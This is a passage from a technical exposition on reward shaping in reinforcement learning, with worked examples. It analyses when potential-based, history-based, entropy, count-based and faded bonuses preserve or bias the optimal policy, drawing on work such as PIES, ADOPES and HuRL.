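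Suppose this potential is 5 in front of the television and 0 elsewhere, again with 50-step episodes and γ = 0.99. Ending an episode in front of the television is worth 0.605 × 5, or about 3. The next episode starts at a potential of 5, which shaping subtracts from the return of every policy. The agent therefore can't avoid this loss by choosing another policy, and it can gain the same advantage again by returning to the television. If returning means missing a goal with a discounted value of 2, the gap is 2 in every episode.

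When a bounded potential can fall, the argument above still limits the gap to γᴺ times the difference between the potential's highest and lowest values, about 3 in this example. Unlike the bound for a potential that never falls, this bound does not shrink as training continues.

It is not enough for φ to converge, either, because a bounded potential that can only fall also converges but can bias the shaped optimum for ever. Suppose φ starts at 5 and drops permanently to 0 when the agent first crosses a bridge, and the goal on the other side has a discounted value of 2. Crossing reduces the terminal term by about 3, so the shaped optimum stays on the near side and has a gap of 2. Since the agent never crosses, the potential never drops, and the agent faces the same choice in the next episode. The agent can keep the advantage from a falling potential indefinitely by avoiding the event that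 would remove it, whereas it uses up the advantage from a rising potential by collecting it.

Lidayan and colleagues' remedy for Curiosity is to split it into two potentials. The novelty of the current state, which can go up and down, becomes an ordinary potential over states, for which the exact guarantee holds if the potential is zero at the end of each episode. The agent's knowledge of how the world works becomes a history potential. They measure it by how far the prediction model's error on a fixed set of transitions has fallen since training began. This accuracy cannot exceed the initial error, so it has a ceiling. It may slip back, however, so they use a smoothed running maximum:

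new φ = ½ × old φ + ½ × (the larger of old φ and the current accuracy)

This formula never lowers φ. Watching a random television can improve the model's accuracy only up to a point, after which it no longer raises the potential.

They also suggest replacing the set of transitions from time to time, so that the agent always has something left to learn. Each set must stay fixed for enough episodes for φ to converge. Each replacement can let φ rise again, so the finite limit on the sum of the gaps applies between replacements, not to a training run with endlessly many of them.

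### When episodes differ in length

Even a constant potential can cause a permanent bias if the agent can influence how long an episode lasts. With φ = 10 and γ = 0.9, the terminal term is 9 if the episode ends at step 1 and about 3.5 if it ends at step 10. Suppose leaving at once has a task return of 0, while staying for ten steps has a discounted task return of 5. Ignoring the starting potential, which is the same in both cases, the shaped returns are 9 and about 8.5. The optimal policy under the shaped reward therefore leaves at once, and its task return is 5 lower than if it stayed. Since φ is already constant, waiting for it to converge doesn't remove the bias.

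Lidayan and colleagues keep the last potential but give it the same weight in every episode. If an episode ends early, they treat the history as frozen and add the shaping terms that the agent would have received by waiting until the maximum length N. In practice, if the episode ends at step n, they multiply the last potential φ by γᴺ⁻ⁿ. The terminal term is then γⁿ × γᴺ⁻ⁿφ = γᴺφ, which doesn't depend on n. In the example, with a maximum of ten steps, ending at step 1 now also leaves a terminal term of about 3.5. Before subtracting the common constant, the shaped return is about 8.5 for staying and 3.5 for leaving, so staying is optimal under the shaped reward.

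With this correction, the bounds above hold for episodes of varying length if N is the maximum length. A larger maximum makes the multiplier for an early ending smaller. With no maximum, the multiplier would be zero, which gives Grześ's rule that the final potential must be zero. This would restore exact invariance, but the agent would no longer receive any lasting reward for its discoveries.

### When the learner never plays the shaped optimum

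The formula in Theorem 4.3 concerns the shaped optimum at every late training step, regardless of what the learner does. The proof also assumes that the learner reaches this optimum. If it doesn't, φ can stop increasing before it reaches its maximum.

Suppose φ counts visited states and only one state is still unvisited. Visiting it lowers the task return by 0.5, but with 50-step episodes and γ = 0.99 it adds 0.605 to the terminal term. The shaped optimum therefore includes this visit and has a gap of 0.5. A single visit during training would bring the gap to zero, but if the learner keeps to states it has already visited, φ does not change and the gap will still be 0.5 after a billion steps.

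The total expected gap is still finite if the learner plays the shaped optimum only in some episodes. Suppose it does so in each episode with probability at least p, independently of what happens in that episode. φ cannot fall in the other episodes, so they undo none of the progress. The expected gaps of the shaped optimum then sum to at most γᴺ(sup φ − φ(h₀))/p, which is ten times the earlier bound when p = 0.1.

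### The exact guarantee for learning algorithms

Lidayan and colleagues' Theorem 4.2 is the exact guarantee for learning algorithms mentioned earlier. They score an algorithm over its whole lifetime. The algorithm does not know which world it is in, and its score is an average over the prior, a known probability distribution over possible worlds. They call an algorithm with the highest possible score Bayes-optimal.

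Shaping changes every algorithm's score over such a life by the same amount, −φ(h₀), so the same algorithms remain Bayes-optimal. Bahrpeyma therefore classifies Theorem 4.2 as exact preservation and Theorem 4.3 as a weaker formal result, since a gap can fall below every tolerance without reaching zero.

Theorem 4.2 does not require the potential to rise. The Curiosity potential that rises in front of a television is harmless here, because the algorithm's score includes the later drop. Lidayan and colleagues therefore consider it suitable for meta-reinforcement learning, in which a training process searches for a good learning algorithm. The same potential can permanently bias a learner that optimises each episode separately, because the drop occurs in an episode that is not counted in the current policy's return.

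However, the theorem needs a condition that its statement leaves out. Bahrpeyma requires a bounded potential for the cancellation to work over an infinite horizon, and a history potential needs a similar restriction. Without one, every bonus would qualify as a BAMPF. Each history has exactly one predecessor, so for any bonus F a designer can define φ step by step:

φ(h_t) = (φ(h_{t−1}) + F(h_t))/γ

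Suppose an algorithm receives a bonus of 1 for every step it spends watching television, with γ = 0.9 and a starting potential of 0. The formula gives potentials of about 1.11, 2.35 and 3.72 after one, two and three steps, and each shaping term is exactly 1, as required. But the potentials eventually grow as fast as discounting shrinks them. The leftover term γⁿφ(h_n) equals the discounted sum of the first n bonuses, which approaches 10 instead of 0 as n grows. An algorithm that watches television for ever therefore keeps the whole bonus.

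A bounded potential excludes this case, but so does the weaker condition that γⁿφ(h_n) shrinks to zero under every algorithm. The count of distinct images seen on the infinite television meets the weaker condition because it grows by at most 1 per step, while γⁿ shrinks exponentially. The infinite television therefore permanently biases the best policy for a single episode, but it does not change which learning algorithm is best over a lifetime.

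Theorem 4.2 also includes the converse, that only BAMPFs guarantee this invariance in every environment. Suppose a bonus favours one action by an amount Δ that no potential can account for. Lidayan and colleagues then construct a task that gives the other action an extra reward of Δ/2, which makes that action better by Δ/2 on the task but worse by Δ/2 under the shaped reward. In the similar earlier example of a detour from X through Y to the exit, where the bonus is 3, the direct route would be ahead by 1.5 on the task and behind by 1.5 after shaping.

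This converse, like the one for ordinary potentials, can hold only for bonuses that do not depend on the task reward. The definition of a history bonus allows that dependence, because a history contains the observed task rewards.

### Algorithms that look only k steps ahead

Finding a Bayes-optimal algorithm is usually infeasible, so Lidayan and colleagues also consider approximately optimal ones. As with ordinary potentials, if an algorithm's lifetime shaped return is within ε of the best, its lifetime task return is also within ε of the best.

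Their Corollary A.2 covers an algorithm that maximises the shaped return over its first k steps and ignores everything after that. Its regret is the difference between the best possible lifetime score and its own. If the potential always lies between −φ_max and φ_max, and the task reward between −R_max and R_max, then

regret ≤ 2γᵏ(φ_max + R_max × γ/(1 − γ))

The first part comes from shaping. Stopping the sum after k steps leaves a terminal term, as at the end of an episode. In the worst case the chosen algorithm ends with a potential of φ_max and the algorithm with the best k-step task return ends with −φ_max. The chosen algorithm can then win the shaped comparison even if its task return over these steps is lower by 2γᵏφ_max. (A sum that includes step k leaves a weight of γᵏ⁺¹, not the γᵏ in the published derivation, but since γᵏ⁺¹ is smaller, the bound is still correct.)

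The second part comes from the rewards the algorithm ignored. After step k, a Bayes-optimal algorithm might earn R_max on every step while the chosen algorithm earns −R_max. With discounting, this difference adds up to at most 2γᵏ⁺¹R_max/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, φ_max = 10 and R_max = 1, the bound is 218γᵏ, of which shaping accounts for 20γᵏ. The remaining 198γᵏ would be there without shaping, because the algorithm does not plan far enough ahead. At k = 200 the whole bound is about 29, and shaping contributes about 2.7. At k = 1,000 these figures fall to about 0.009 and 0.0009. Unlike the bound for a rising potential, this bound does not improve as the learner makes discoveries, because it depends on the full range of the potential and not on how far the potential can still rise.

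## When the gap closes completely and when it never does

For bounded potentials that never decrease, the guarantee is that the shaped optimum's shortfall eventually drops below every tolerance, though it may never reach zero. In many tasks, however, every available policy is either optimal or worse by at least some fixed amount, so the shortfall must be zero once it drops below that amount.

### A tolerance below the policy gap

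A deterministic policy picks one action in each state, so if there are finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many deterministic policies. For example, ten states with four actions each give 4¹⁰, or about a million. Unless every policy is optimal, the policy gap is the difference between the best and second-best expected unshaped returns among these policies. If these are 10 and 9.7, the policy gap is 0.3, and any deterministic policy within 0.2 of optimal must be optimal.

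Eventual approximate optimality means that, for every tolerance, there is a training step H after which any shaped optimum has a gap below that tolerance. For a tolerance of 0.2, a deterministic shaped optimum after step H has a gap below 0.2, and therefore a gap of 0.

The policy gap also limits how often the shaped optimum can be wrong. For episodes of equal length in which the learner always plays the shaped optimum, the expected gaps add up to at most γᴺ(sup φ − φ(h₀)). Each episode with a suboptimal deterministic policy contributes at least the policy gap, so

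expected number of suboptimal episodes ≤ γᴺ(sup φ − φ(h₀)) / policy gap

A task with one-step episodes and γ = 1 shows the switch to exact optimality. Lever A pays 1 and lever B pays 0.9, so the policy gap is 0.1. The potential is φ = 1 − 2⁻ᵐ after m pulls of B, which means that each pull of B raises it by half as much as the one before:

| Earlier pulls of B | Rise in φ from one more | Shaped reward for B | Shaped reward for A |
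|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.15 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 1.025 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.0625 | 0.9625 | 1 |

The shaped optimum picks B three times and then A forever. Its gap is 0.1 in the first three episodes and exactly 0 after that. The formula above allows ten suboptimal episodes.

The potential stops at 0.875 in this example because pulling A doesn't change it. An evaluator who knew only the ceiling of 1 would calculate that the potential can still rise by 0.125. That is more than the policy gap, so the evaluator could never conclude that the shaped optimum had become exact. An evaluator who used the rise available in a single episode, 0.0625, could conclude this.

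A smaller policy gap delays the switch. If B's reward were 0.999, the optimal policy under the shaped reward would choose B nine times. Policy gaps can be very small even where a mistake greatly reduces the return. If the agent reaches some state in one episode out of a thousand, and the wrong action there lowers the return by 0.5, two policies that differ only in that state have returns 0.0005 apart.

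Lidayan and colleagues describe a related effect that comes from the learner's limited precision rather than from the task. They consider algorithms that plan k steps ahead and treat returns less than d apart as equal. Once 2γᵏφ_max is below d, they argue, shaping no longer affects the algorithm's behavior. With γ = 0.99, φ_max = 10 and d = 0.01, this first happens at k = 757. The claim is slightly too strong, since shaping could still widen a difference in returns from 0.008, which is below d, to 0.013, which is above it. An algorithm that shaping does not affect can also be suboptimal. With d = 0.2, for example, it could not distinguish lever A from lever B even without shaping.

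### A continuous action

With a continuous range of actions, there may be no second-best return. For example, suppose an agent chooses a number a between 0 and 1 in each one-step episode, again with γ = 1. The task reward is −a², so the best action is 0. The potential rises by a/n² in episode n, so it never decreases and cannot exceed 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … ≈ 1.64. It therefore meets both conditions of the theorem.

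In episode n the agent maximises −a² + a/n². Setting the derivative to zero gives a = 1/(2n²), so the gap is a² = 1/(4n⁴). The gap is 0.25 in the first episode, about 0.016 in the second and 0.000025 in the tenth. It eventually falls below any positive tolerance but never reaches zero.

Restricting the agent to the actions 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on would create a policy gap of 0.0001. The shaped optimum would then be exactly 0 from the eleventh episode on. This works because the best action lies on the grid. If the best action were 0.005, the grid would cause a small permanent loss compared with the continuous optimum.

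### Policies that choose at random

Allowing random choices also removes the policy gap, even with only two levers. In the first example, a policy that pulls B with probability p falls short of the best by 0.1p, which can be arbitrarily small. This is harmless if the reward depends only on states and actions, because some deterministic policy is then always optimal, and a stochastic policy can match it only by mixing equally good actions. Rewards that depend on the history need separate treatment, because the best policy may have to be random.

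Consider episodes of two pulls, with levers that pay 1 and 0.9 per pull as before, and a policy that cannot remember its first pull. The potential rises by b if the episode contains one pull of each lever. Choosing B with probability p costs 0.2p in task return and produces a mixed episode with probability 2p(1 − p). The best choice under the shaped reward is

p = ½(1 − 0.1/b) if b is above 0.1, and p = 0 otherwise

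For b = 0.5, this gives p = 0.4 and a gap of 0.08. The two deterministic policies, always A and always B, have returns of 2 and 1.8, so the policy gap is 0.2. The shaped optimum is within the policy gap but still not optimal, so the earlier argument fails.

A different comparison repairs it when φ can no longer rise much. Here g is the smallest loss from taking one suboptimal action and acting optimally afterwards, and ρ is the most that φ can rise in one episode. The argument assumes that the state alone determines which actions are optimal. If the shaped optimum takes a suboptimal action with probability q during an episode of N steps, it loses at least γᴺ⁻¹gq in task return. Replacing its suboptimal actions with optimal ones leaves the episode unchanged with probability 1 − q, so the expected final potential falls by at most qρ, or γᴺqρ after discounting. If γρ is below g, the replacement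 is an improvement for every q above zero, so the shaped optimum must have q = 0 and a gap of exactly 0. In the example g is 0.1 and ρ is b, which agrees with the formula for p.

But a bounded potential that never decreases may never reach this point. Suppose that only the first mixed episode raises φ, by 0.1(1 + 1/n²) if it is episode n. Until then, the shaped optimum pulls B with probability 1/(2(n² + 1)). This probability shrinks so fast that in about 35% of runs no mixed episode ever occurs. In those runs, the gap in episode n is 0.1/(n² + 1), which is always positive, even though the task has only two levers.

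The problem goes away if policies can remember the current episode. There are still finitely many deterministic policies with this memory, and one of them is always a shaped optimum. The original argument then applies, with the policy gap measured over this larger set. In the example, this set includes "A, then B", which has a return of 1.9, so the policy gap is 0.1.

### Why a small bonus may change nothing

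Geometry explains why the gap closes completely with two levers but not with the reward −a². In a finite task with a fixed reward, finding the best policy is a linear program, which means maximising a weighted sum within flat boundaries. The unknowns are the shares of discounted time the agent spends on each state-action pair. The possible shares form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and finitely many corners, and deterministic policies correspond to corners.

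*Fisher-Rao Gradient Flows of Linear Programs and State-Action Natural Policy Gradients* (Müller, Çaycı and Montúfar, 2024) proves that, in a linear program over a polytope, moving a distance x away from the set of solutions lowers the objective by at least Δx, where Δ is the smallest slope along any edge from an optimal corner to a worse one. If an added term can gain at most Lx over the same distance, and L is smaller than Δ, the gain is always less than the loss. Every best solution of the altered problem therefore also solves the original.

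The idea that a perturbed linear program can keep an exact solution is much older. Mangasarian and Meyer (1979), in *Nonlinear Perturbation of Linear Programs*, showed that one can add a differentiable, convex or Lipschitz continuous function to the objective of any solvable linear program in such a way that the solution stays exact. (A Lipschitz continuous function is one whose slope has a limit.)

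Even a shaping bonus that isn't derived from a potential is therefore harmless in a finite task if it is small enough. In the earlier example of a detour through Y, where the direct route's reward is 1 higher, the direct route would be optimal if the bonus were 0.9 instead of 3. Schedules that lower a bonus during training can therefore reach exact optimality before the bonus reaches zero.

The reward −a² has no such corner at its best point, a = 0. It is almost flat there, so a small step away lowers the reward by less than even a tiny bonus adds. If the task reward were −a/2 instead, with the same potential, the shaped optimum would be 1 in the first episode and exactly 0 from the second one on. Exact optimality is therefore possible with a continuous action if the reward falls steeply enough on either side of the best action.

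### An entropy bonus at a fixed temperature

An entropy bonus can keep the gap open for a different reason. Entropy measures how random a choice is. It is 0 if the policy always picks the same action and log|A| (natural log) if it picks all |A| actions equally often. To stop the agent from settling on one action too early, many learning algorithms add the entropy of the policy's action probabilities, multiplied by a temperature τ, to the reward at each step. The agent can't use up this bonus the way it uses up discoveries, because the bonus depends on the current policy and not on what the agent has already seen.

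Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, give the optimal policy for a reward of this kind. If the policy is free to favour any action, the probability of each action in a state is proportional to

exp(Q(s, a)/τ)

where Q(s, a) is the best achievable return after that action, including future entropy bonuses. Since an exponential is never zero, the policy takes every action with positive probability at every τ above zero.

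As with a history potential, the shaped optimum can give up no more task return than it gains in bonuses. Entropy bonuses are worth at most τ log|A| per step, so in a task that never ends

optimality gap ≤ τ log|A|/(1 − γ)

For two actions with rewards 0.1 apart in a one-step task, the exact loss is 0.1/(1 + e^(0.1/τ)). It is often much smaller than the bound, which in this case is τ log 2:

| Temperature τ | Probability of the worse action | Exact loss | Bound |
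|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.027 | 0.069 |
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.012 | 0.035 |
| 0.01 | 0.000045 | 0.0000045 | 0.0069 |

*Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves that the loss shrinks this fast in general. Up to a power of 1/τ, the loss behaves like e^(−g/τ), where g is again the smallest loss from a single suboptimal action. Unlike the policy gap, g doesn't get smaller when the mistake occurs in a rare state. The paper also proves a matching lower bound, so the exponent cannot be improved, and the loss at a fixed temperature is never zero unless every action is optimal. The result assumes that the agent can visit every state.

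Müller, Çaycı and Montúfar had proved a similar estimate for linear programs with an added entropy term. This term measures the entropy of the whole distribution over states and actions, whereas the usual bonus covers only the choice of action within each state. Their exponent is the slope Δ from the previous section. Earlier estimates used the difference in value between the best corner and the others without dividing by the distance between them. That difference can be arbitrarily small while the slope stays at 1, so the older estimates could be far too pessimistic. The new exponent is exact when the polytope contains all probability distributions, but they found numerically that it is only sometimes exact for other polytopes.

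The slope also explains why an entropy bonus moves the optimum a little, however small τ is. Shifting a small probability p from the better lever to the worse one lowers expected reward by 0.1p but raises the entropy bonus by about τp log(1/p). Because log(1/p) grows without limit as p approaches zero, no finite Δ can outweigh it, and the argument for small bonuses does not apply. The gain exceeds the loss until p is roughly e^(−0.1/τ), which gives the exponential rate.

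Other rewards for randomness can cause larger losses. Müller and Cayci also consider a term built from the logarithms of the action probabilities, for which the loss shrinks only in proportion to τ. In the two-action example with τ = 0.01, adding τ times the sum of these logarithms gives a loss of about 0.009, roughly 2,000 times the loss from the entropy bonus.

Potential-based shaping neither causes nor cures the loss from entropy. Adamczyk and colleagues prove that it still shifts the values of all actions in a state equally, so the action probabilities and the gap stay the same. With a history potential the two sources of error add up. In episodes of N steps, the gap is at most

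γᴺ × (expected rise in φ) + τ log|A| × (1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ)

As the agent makes its discoveries, the first part can shrink to zero, but the second remains for as long as τ does.

### Taking the most likely action

The evaluator can often remove the second part without lowering τ by running the greedy policy, which always takes the most probable action. In the two-action example, the better action is more likely at every temperature, so the greedy policy is already exact at τ = 0.05, although the stochastic policy loses 0.012.

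In longer tasks the greedy policy can be wrong if τ is too high, because Q includes entropy bonuses from later steps. Suppose route X leads to a state with a single action whose reward is 1, and route Y leads to a state with ten actions whose rewards are each 0.9. Without discounting, Y has a value of 0.9 + τ log 10. At τ = 0.05 this is about 1.015, so the greedy policy takes Y and has a gap of 0.1. Below a temperature of about 0.043 it takes X and is exactly optimal.

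Future entropy can raise the value of an action by at most γτ log|A|/(1 − γ). If this amount is smaller than g, no suboptimal action can overtake an optimal one, so the greedy policy is optimal. With four actions, γ = 0.99 and g = 0.1, any temperature τ below about 0.0007 meets this condition. The condition is often much stricter than necessary because it allows for the largest possible entropy bonus at every future step.

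Greedy selection also helps in the two-pull example. The shaped optimum's probability of choosing B is always below one half, so taking the more likely lever gives A both times. Greedy selection makes no difference in the continuous example, because the shaped optimum, a = 1/(2n²), is already deterministic.

Exact optimality is also unreliable when the bonus rewards variety in the actions the agent has taken. In the task with a hundred levers, such a bonus kept changing which lever the agent preferred. A greedy policy that sees only the task's single state always pulls the same lever, so whether the policy is exactly optimal depends on when training stops.

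A board game with a deterministic policy has a policy gap, so a bounded potential that never decreases eventually leaves no error in the shaped optimum. For a robot that chooses its motor forces from a continuous range, the error may shrink without ever reaching zero. If training also includes an entropy bonus at a fixed temperature, the stochastic policy still has some loss in both cases, and a greedy policy removes it if the temperature is low enough. Designers can choose the set of policies and how the final action is selected, but they rarely know the policy gap, because finding the best and second-best returns requires nearly solving the task.

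## Shaping that is faded out or switched off

A designer who doesn't know the policy gap can still reach optimality by shrinking the shaping term during training. This works for any bonus, even one that isn't derived from a potential, because the size of the bonus limits how much task return the shaped optimum can lose.

### A bound from the size of the bonus

Suppose the shaping term always lies between −η and η. Since η + γη + γ²η + … = η/(1 − γ), its discounted total lies between −η/(1 − γ) and η/(1 − γ), however long the episode. In the worst case, shaping lowers the return of an optimal policy by η/(1 − γ) and raises the return of some other policy by the same amount. That other policy can win the shaped comparison only if its task return is lower by no more than the sum of the two, so

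gap of the shaped optimum ≤ 2η/(1 − γ)

With η = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 2. In a task that gives a reward of up to 1 on every step, returns can reach 100, so a loss of 2 hardly matters. But if the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 100 steps away, the best return is about 0.37 and the bound is useless. In that task, a bonus of 0.01 per step for standing still adds up to 1 after discounting, so the optimal policy under the shaped reward never leaves the start.

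If the bonus is never negative, the bound halves to η/(1 − γ). The earlier bound for entropy bonuses is an example, with η = τ log|A|.

Suppose the bonus fades, and let η_t be the largest size it can have from training step t onwards. If η_t tends to zero, eventual approximate optimality follows, and in this case H can be calculated as the step after which η_t stays below ε(1 − γ)/2. For γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of ε = 0.1, that threshold is 0.0005. A bonus that fades as 1/t falls below it after 2,000 steps, and one that fades as 1/√t after 4 million. If η_t reaches zero, the shaped optimum is exactly optimal from that step on. In a finite task, it becomes exactly optimal sooner, once the bonus is too small to outweigh the loss from any mistake.

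### Advice scaled to zero

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) aims for a method that accepts advice in any form, keeps the optimal policy, and speeds up learning when the advice is good. In one example, the goal is in the bottom right corner of a grid, and the advice is a reward of 1 for every move right or down.

Harutyunyan and colleagues had tried to meet these aims by converting the advice into a potential. Their method learns a potential Φ(s, a) for each state and action such that, on average,

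Φ(s, a) = −advice + γΦ(s′, a′)

The shaping term γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) then equals the advice. Behboudian and colleagues found a flaw in the proof that this shaping preserves the optimal policy. A potential that depends on the action changes Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a), which can change the best action. The correction at training step t is to add back the current potential, Φ_t, not the initial one, so the problem remains even if Φ starts at zero, contrary to what Harutyunyan and colleagues had argued.

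Behboudian and colleagues tested this on a grid of four cells with advice that rewarded moving away from the goal. The agent never settled on the shortest route, even with more exploration. Adding Φ_t back when choosing actions restored the optimal policy, but an agent with good advice then learned more slowly than one with no advice. They say this happens because, if the advice is always positive, Φ becomes more negative as the agent learns it, so the correction takes away more than the earlier shaping rewards had added.

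Their own method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from the task reward and, separately, Φ from the advice, and it picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

Because Φ adds up the negative of the advice, −Φ is the return the agent can expect from following the advice. The weight ξ is 1 in the first episode and drops by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. The designer chooses C.

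Bahrpeyma's definition of shaping excludes PIES because PIES adds nothing to the reward, but the bound above still applies. Behboudian and colleagues used Sarsa, which estimates the value of actions under the agent's current policy. If both estimates are accurate for that policy and the policy always picks the action with the highest combined value, the policy is optimal for the reward R + ξ × advice. If the advice is between 0 and 1, the policy's gap is therefore at most ξ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and C = 100, this bound is 50 in episode 51, 1 in episode 100 and 0 from episode 101 on, so it guarantees little until the linear schedule is nearly over.

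Forbes and colleagues object that PIES preserves the optimal policy only by ending the bonus. In a game where an agent rarely finds any reward without a bonus, PIES may remove it while the agent still needs it, and in their test the score fell as ξ approached zero. In 2025 they proposed a different schedule, ADOPES, which keeps the bonus throughout training and phases in the ADOPS correction by multiplying it by a coefficient z that gradually rises from 0 to 1. The correction trims a bonus only where it would change the choice of action.

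The fading bonus becomes safe much earlier in its schedule than ADOPES does. In the earlier example, exit A has a task reward of 1 and a bonus of 5, and exit B has a task reward of 3. If ξ scales the bonus, A's total is 1 + 5ξ, which drops below 3 once ξ is below 0.4, or 60% of the way through the schedule. Under ADOPES with the ideal correction, A's total is about 6 − 3z, which stays above 3 until z reaches 1. If the schedule stopped at 90%, the optimal policy for the shaped reward would take the better exit under the fading bonus and the worse one under ADOPES. In return, ADOPES still gives a bonus of nearly 2 for exit A at the end.

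### Bonuses that fade with each visit

PIES fades out its shaping on a schedule based on time, regardless of what the agent has learned. A count-based bonus depends instead on n, the number of times the agent has taken an action in a given state. In *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, Strehl and Littman (2008) analysed MBIE-EB, a version of the model-based interval estimation algorithm with a bonus of β/√n, where β is a constant. Kolter and Ng, in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, use a bonus of β/n, which shrinks faster.

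The bound for the shaped optimum shrinks sooner when the bonuses fade faster. In a world with 100 states and four actions per state, with β = 1 and γ = 0.99, every bonus must be at most 0.001 to bring the bound down to 0.1. If the bonuses fade as 1/n, this takes 1,000 visits to each of the 400 state-action pairs, or 400,000 steps in total. If they fade as 1/√n, it takes a million visits to each pair, or 400 million steps.

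The agent need not visit every pair that often, because the shaped optimum loses at most as much task reward as it expects to collect in bonuses. A large bonus on an untried action does no harm if the shaped optimum ignores it, and if the agent pursues it, the bonus shrinks with each visit. In one-step episodes, pulling the same lever 10,000 times collects a total bonus of about 200 if the bonus on the nth pull is 1/√n, and about 10 if it is 1/n. An agent playing the shaped optimum can lose no more task reward than these totals by pulling that lever.

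The slower rate is preferable because a real agent has to estimate what its actions are worth. An average of n random rewards typically has an error proportional to 1/√n. A bonus of β/√n shrinks at the same rate as this error, while a bonus of β/n shrinks faster.

Suppose lever A always pays 0.5, and the agent knows this. Lever B pays 1 or 0 at random and is slightly better on average. The agent pulls B as long as B's average so far plus the bonus is at least 0.5. After an unlucky run, it switches to A and never goes back, because it learns nothing more about B.

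| Average pay of B | Bonus | Pulls until the bonus equals B's advantage | Chance of giving up B for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5/n | 50 | 1.2% |
| 0.6 | 2/√n | 400 | under 1% |
| 0.51 | 5/n | 500 | 64% |
| 0.51 | 2/√n | 40,000 | under 1% |

A larger β would fix the problem in the third row, but β would have to grow in proportion to 1 divided by B's advantage. The bonus would then take about as many pulls to fade as the slower one, so nothing would be saved. Every bonus of the form β/nᵖ with p above ½ has the same problem. With a fixed β, an algorithm that uses such a bonus lacks the usual finite-sample guarantee, known as PAC (probably approximately correct), because in some tasks it has a substantial chance of making the same mistake for ever. At the rate 1/√n, by contrast, β has to grow only very slowly as the levers become more alike.

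Kolter and Ng instead aim to match the best Bayesian learner. Their algorithm comes within ε of it after a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem, and *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time* describes the algorithm's exploration as "much greedier" than that of PAC algorithms. The best Bayesian learner may settle for a suboptimal policy, as the caterpillar does. The faster rate therefore suits a designer who cares about reward over the agent's whole life, while the slower rate suits one who cares about the final policy.

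### A heuristic that shortens the horizon

Some methods fade out a guess about the long-term future. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, start from a heuristic h(s), which is a guess at V*(s), the best return achievable from each state. Their method, HuRL, trains the agent with

reward R + (1 − λ)γh(s′) and discount factor λγ

At λ = 0 the agent looks one step ahead and relies on h for everything after that. At λ = 1 it faces the original task. HuRL begins with a low λ and raises it towards 1.

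Apart from a change that doesn't affect the optimal policies, this is potential-based shaping with h as the potential and a lower discount factor for the learner. The lower discount factor breaks the exact guarantee because the shaping term adds the next state's potential, h(s′), with weight γ, but the learner gives the subtraction of h(s′) one step later a weight of only λγ. This leaves (1 − λ)γh(s′) at every step.

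Cheng and colleagues accept this bias because ordinary potential-based shaping does not shorten the horizon. Even if the potential were exactly V*, and looking one step ahead were therefore enough, a learning algorithm with γ = 0.99 would still estimate consequences a hundred steps away. In their robot simulations, potential-based shaping did worse than no shaping, which they attribute partly to the changed scale of the rewards.

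They split the loss in task return into a regret, which arises because the learner hasn't fully solved the reshaped problem, and a bias, which would remain even if it had. The bias is the optimality gap of the shaped optimum. If h is within u of V* in every state, bounding both parts of their formula for the bias gives

gap ≤ 2γ(1 − λ)u/(1 − γ)

This is the general bound with η = γ(1 − λ)u. The corollary that Cheng and colleagues state is looser. It bounds the bias by u(1 − λγ)²/(1 − γ)², which still equals u at λ = 1, where the bias is zero. For γ = 0.99 and u = 0.1, the tighter bound compares with the learner's horizon, 1/(1 − λγ), as follows:

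| λ | Horizon in steps | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 19.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1.98 |
| 0.95 | 17 | 0.99 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

Removing the last of the bias doubles the horizon from 50 steps to 100, which may not be worth it with a limited training budget. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule that Cheng and colleagues found kept λ close to 0.95 throughout, and performance dropped when they held λ constant above 0.98. Because the best schedule never removed the heuristic, the theorem did not guarantee that its shaped optimum was optimal for the original task.

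The bias a given λ causes depends on the heuristic h. Adding a constant to h changes nothing, because only differences between states matter. In a chain of ten states, Cheng and colleagues used the value function of a random policy as the heuristic and recovered the optimal policy at λ = 0.5, although the random policy did badly. The value function of a short-sighted policy led to the wrong behaviour at the same λ, because it ranked the states misleadingly.

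Overestimates are more dangerous than underestimates because they can draw the agent towards states that lead to little reward. Cheng and colleagues call a heuristic improvable if every state has an action for which R + γh(s′) is, on average, at least h(s). They prove that, for such a heuristic, the bias depends only on how far h underestimates V* along the paths of an optimal policy. A designer who builds h from recorded data can therefore set it low in states the data do not cover, as long as the data cover the optimal paths well.

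### Capping hopeful estimates

A rough value function can also reduce exploration of unpromising states. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) modifies UCBVI, an algorithm that plans with its current model and adds count-based bonuses. The modified version, UCBVI-Shaped, receives a guess Ṽ(s) at the optimal value V*(s), and a factor κ such that V*(s) ≤ κṼ(s) for every state. It scales the bonus to roughly κṼ/√n, where n is the visit count, so states that lead only to states with low Ṽ get small bonuses. It also caps its estimate of each state's value at κṼ(s).

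The cap can let the agent leave whole regions unexplored. Suppose the best return from a junction is 10, and κṼ caps the return from the left corridor at 6. Without the cap, the agent might value the unexplored corridor at 50 and search all of it. With the cap, it values the left turn at 6 plus a shrinking bonus. Once the bonus falls below 4, the agent stops turning left and never sees the rest of the corridor.

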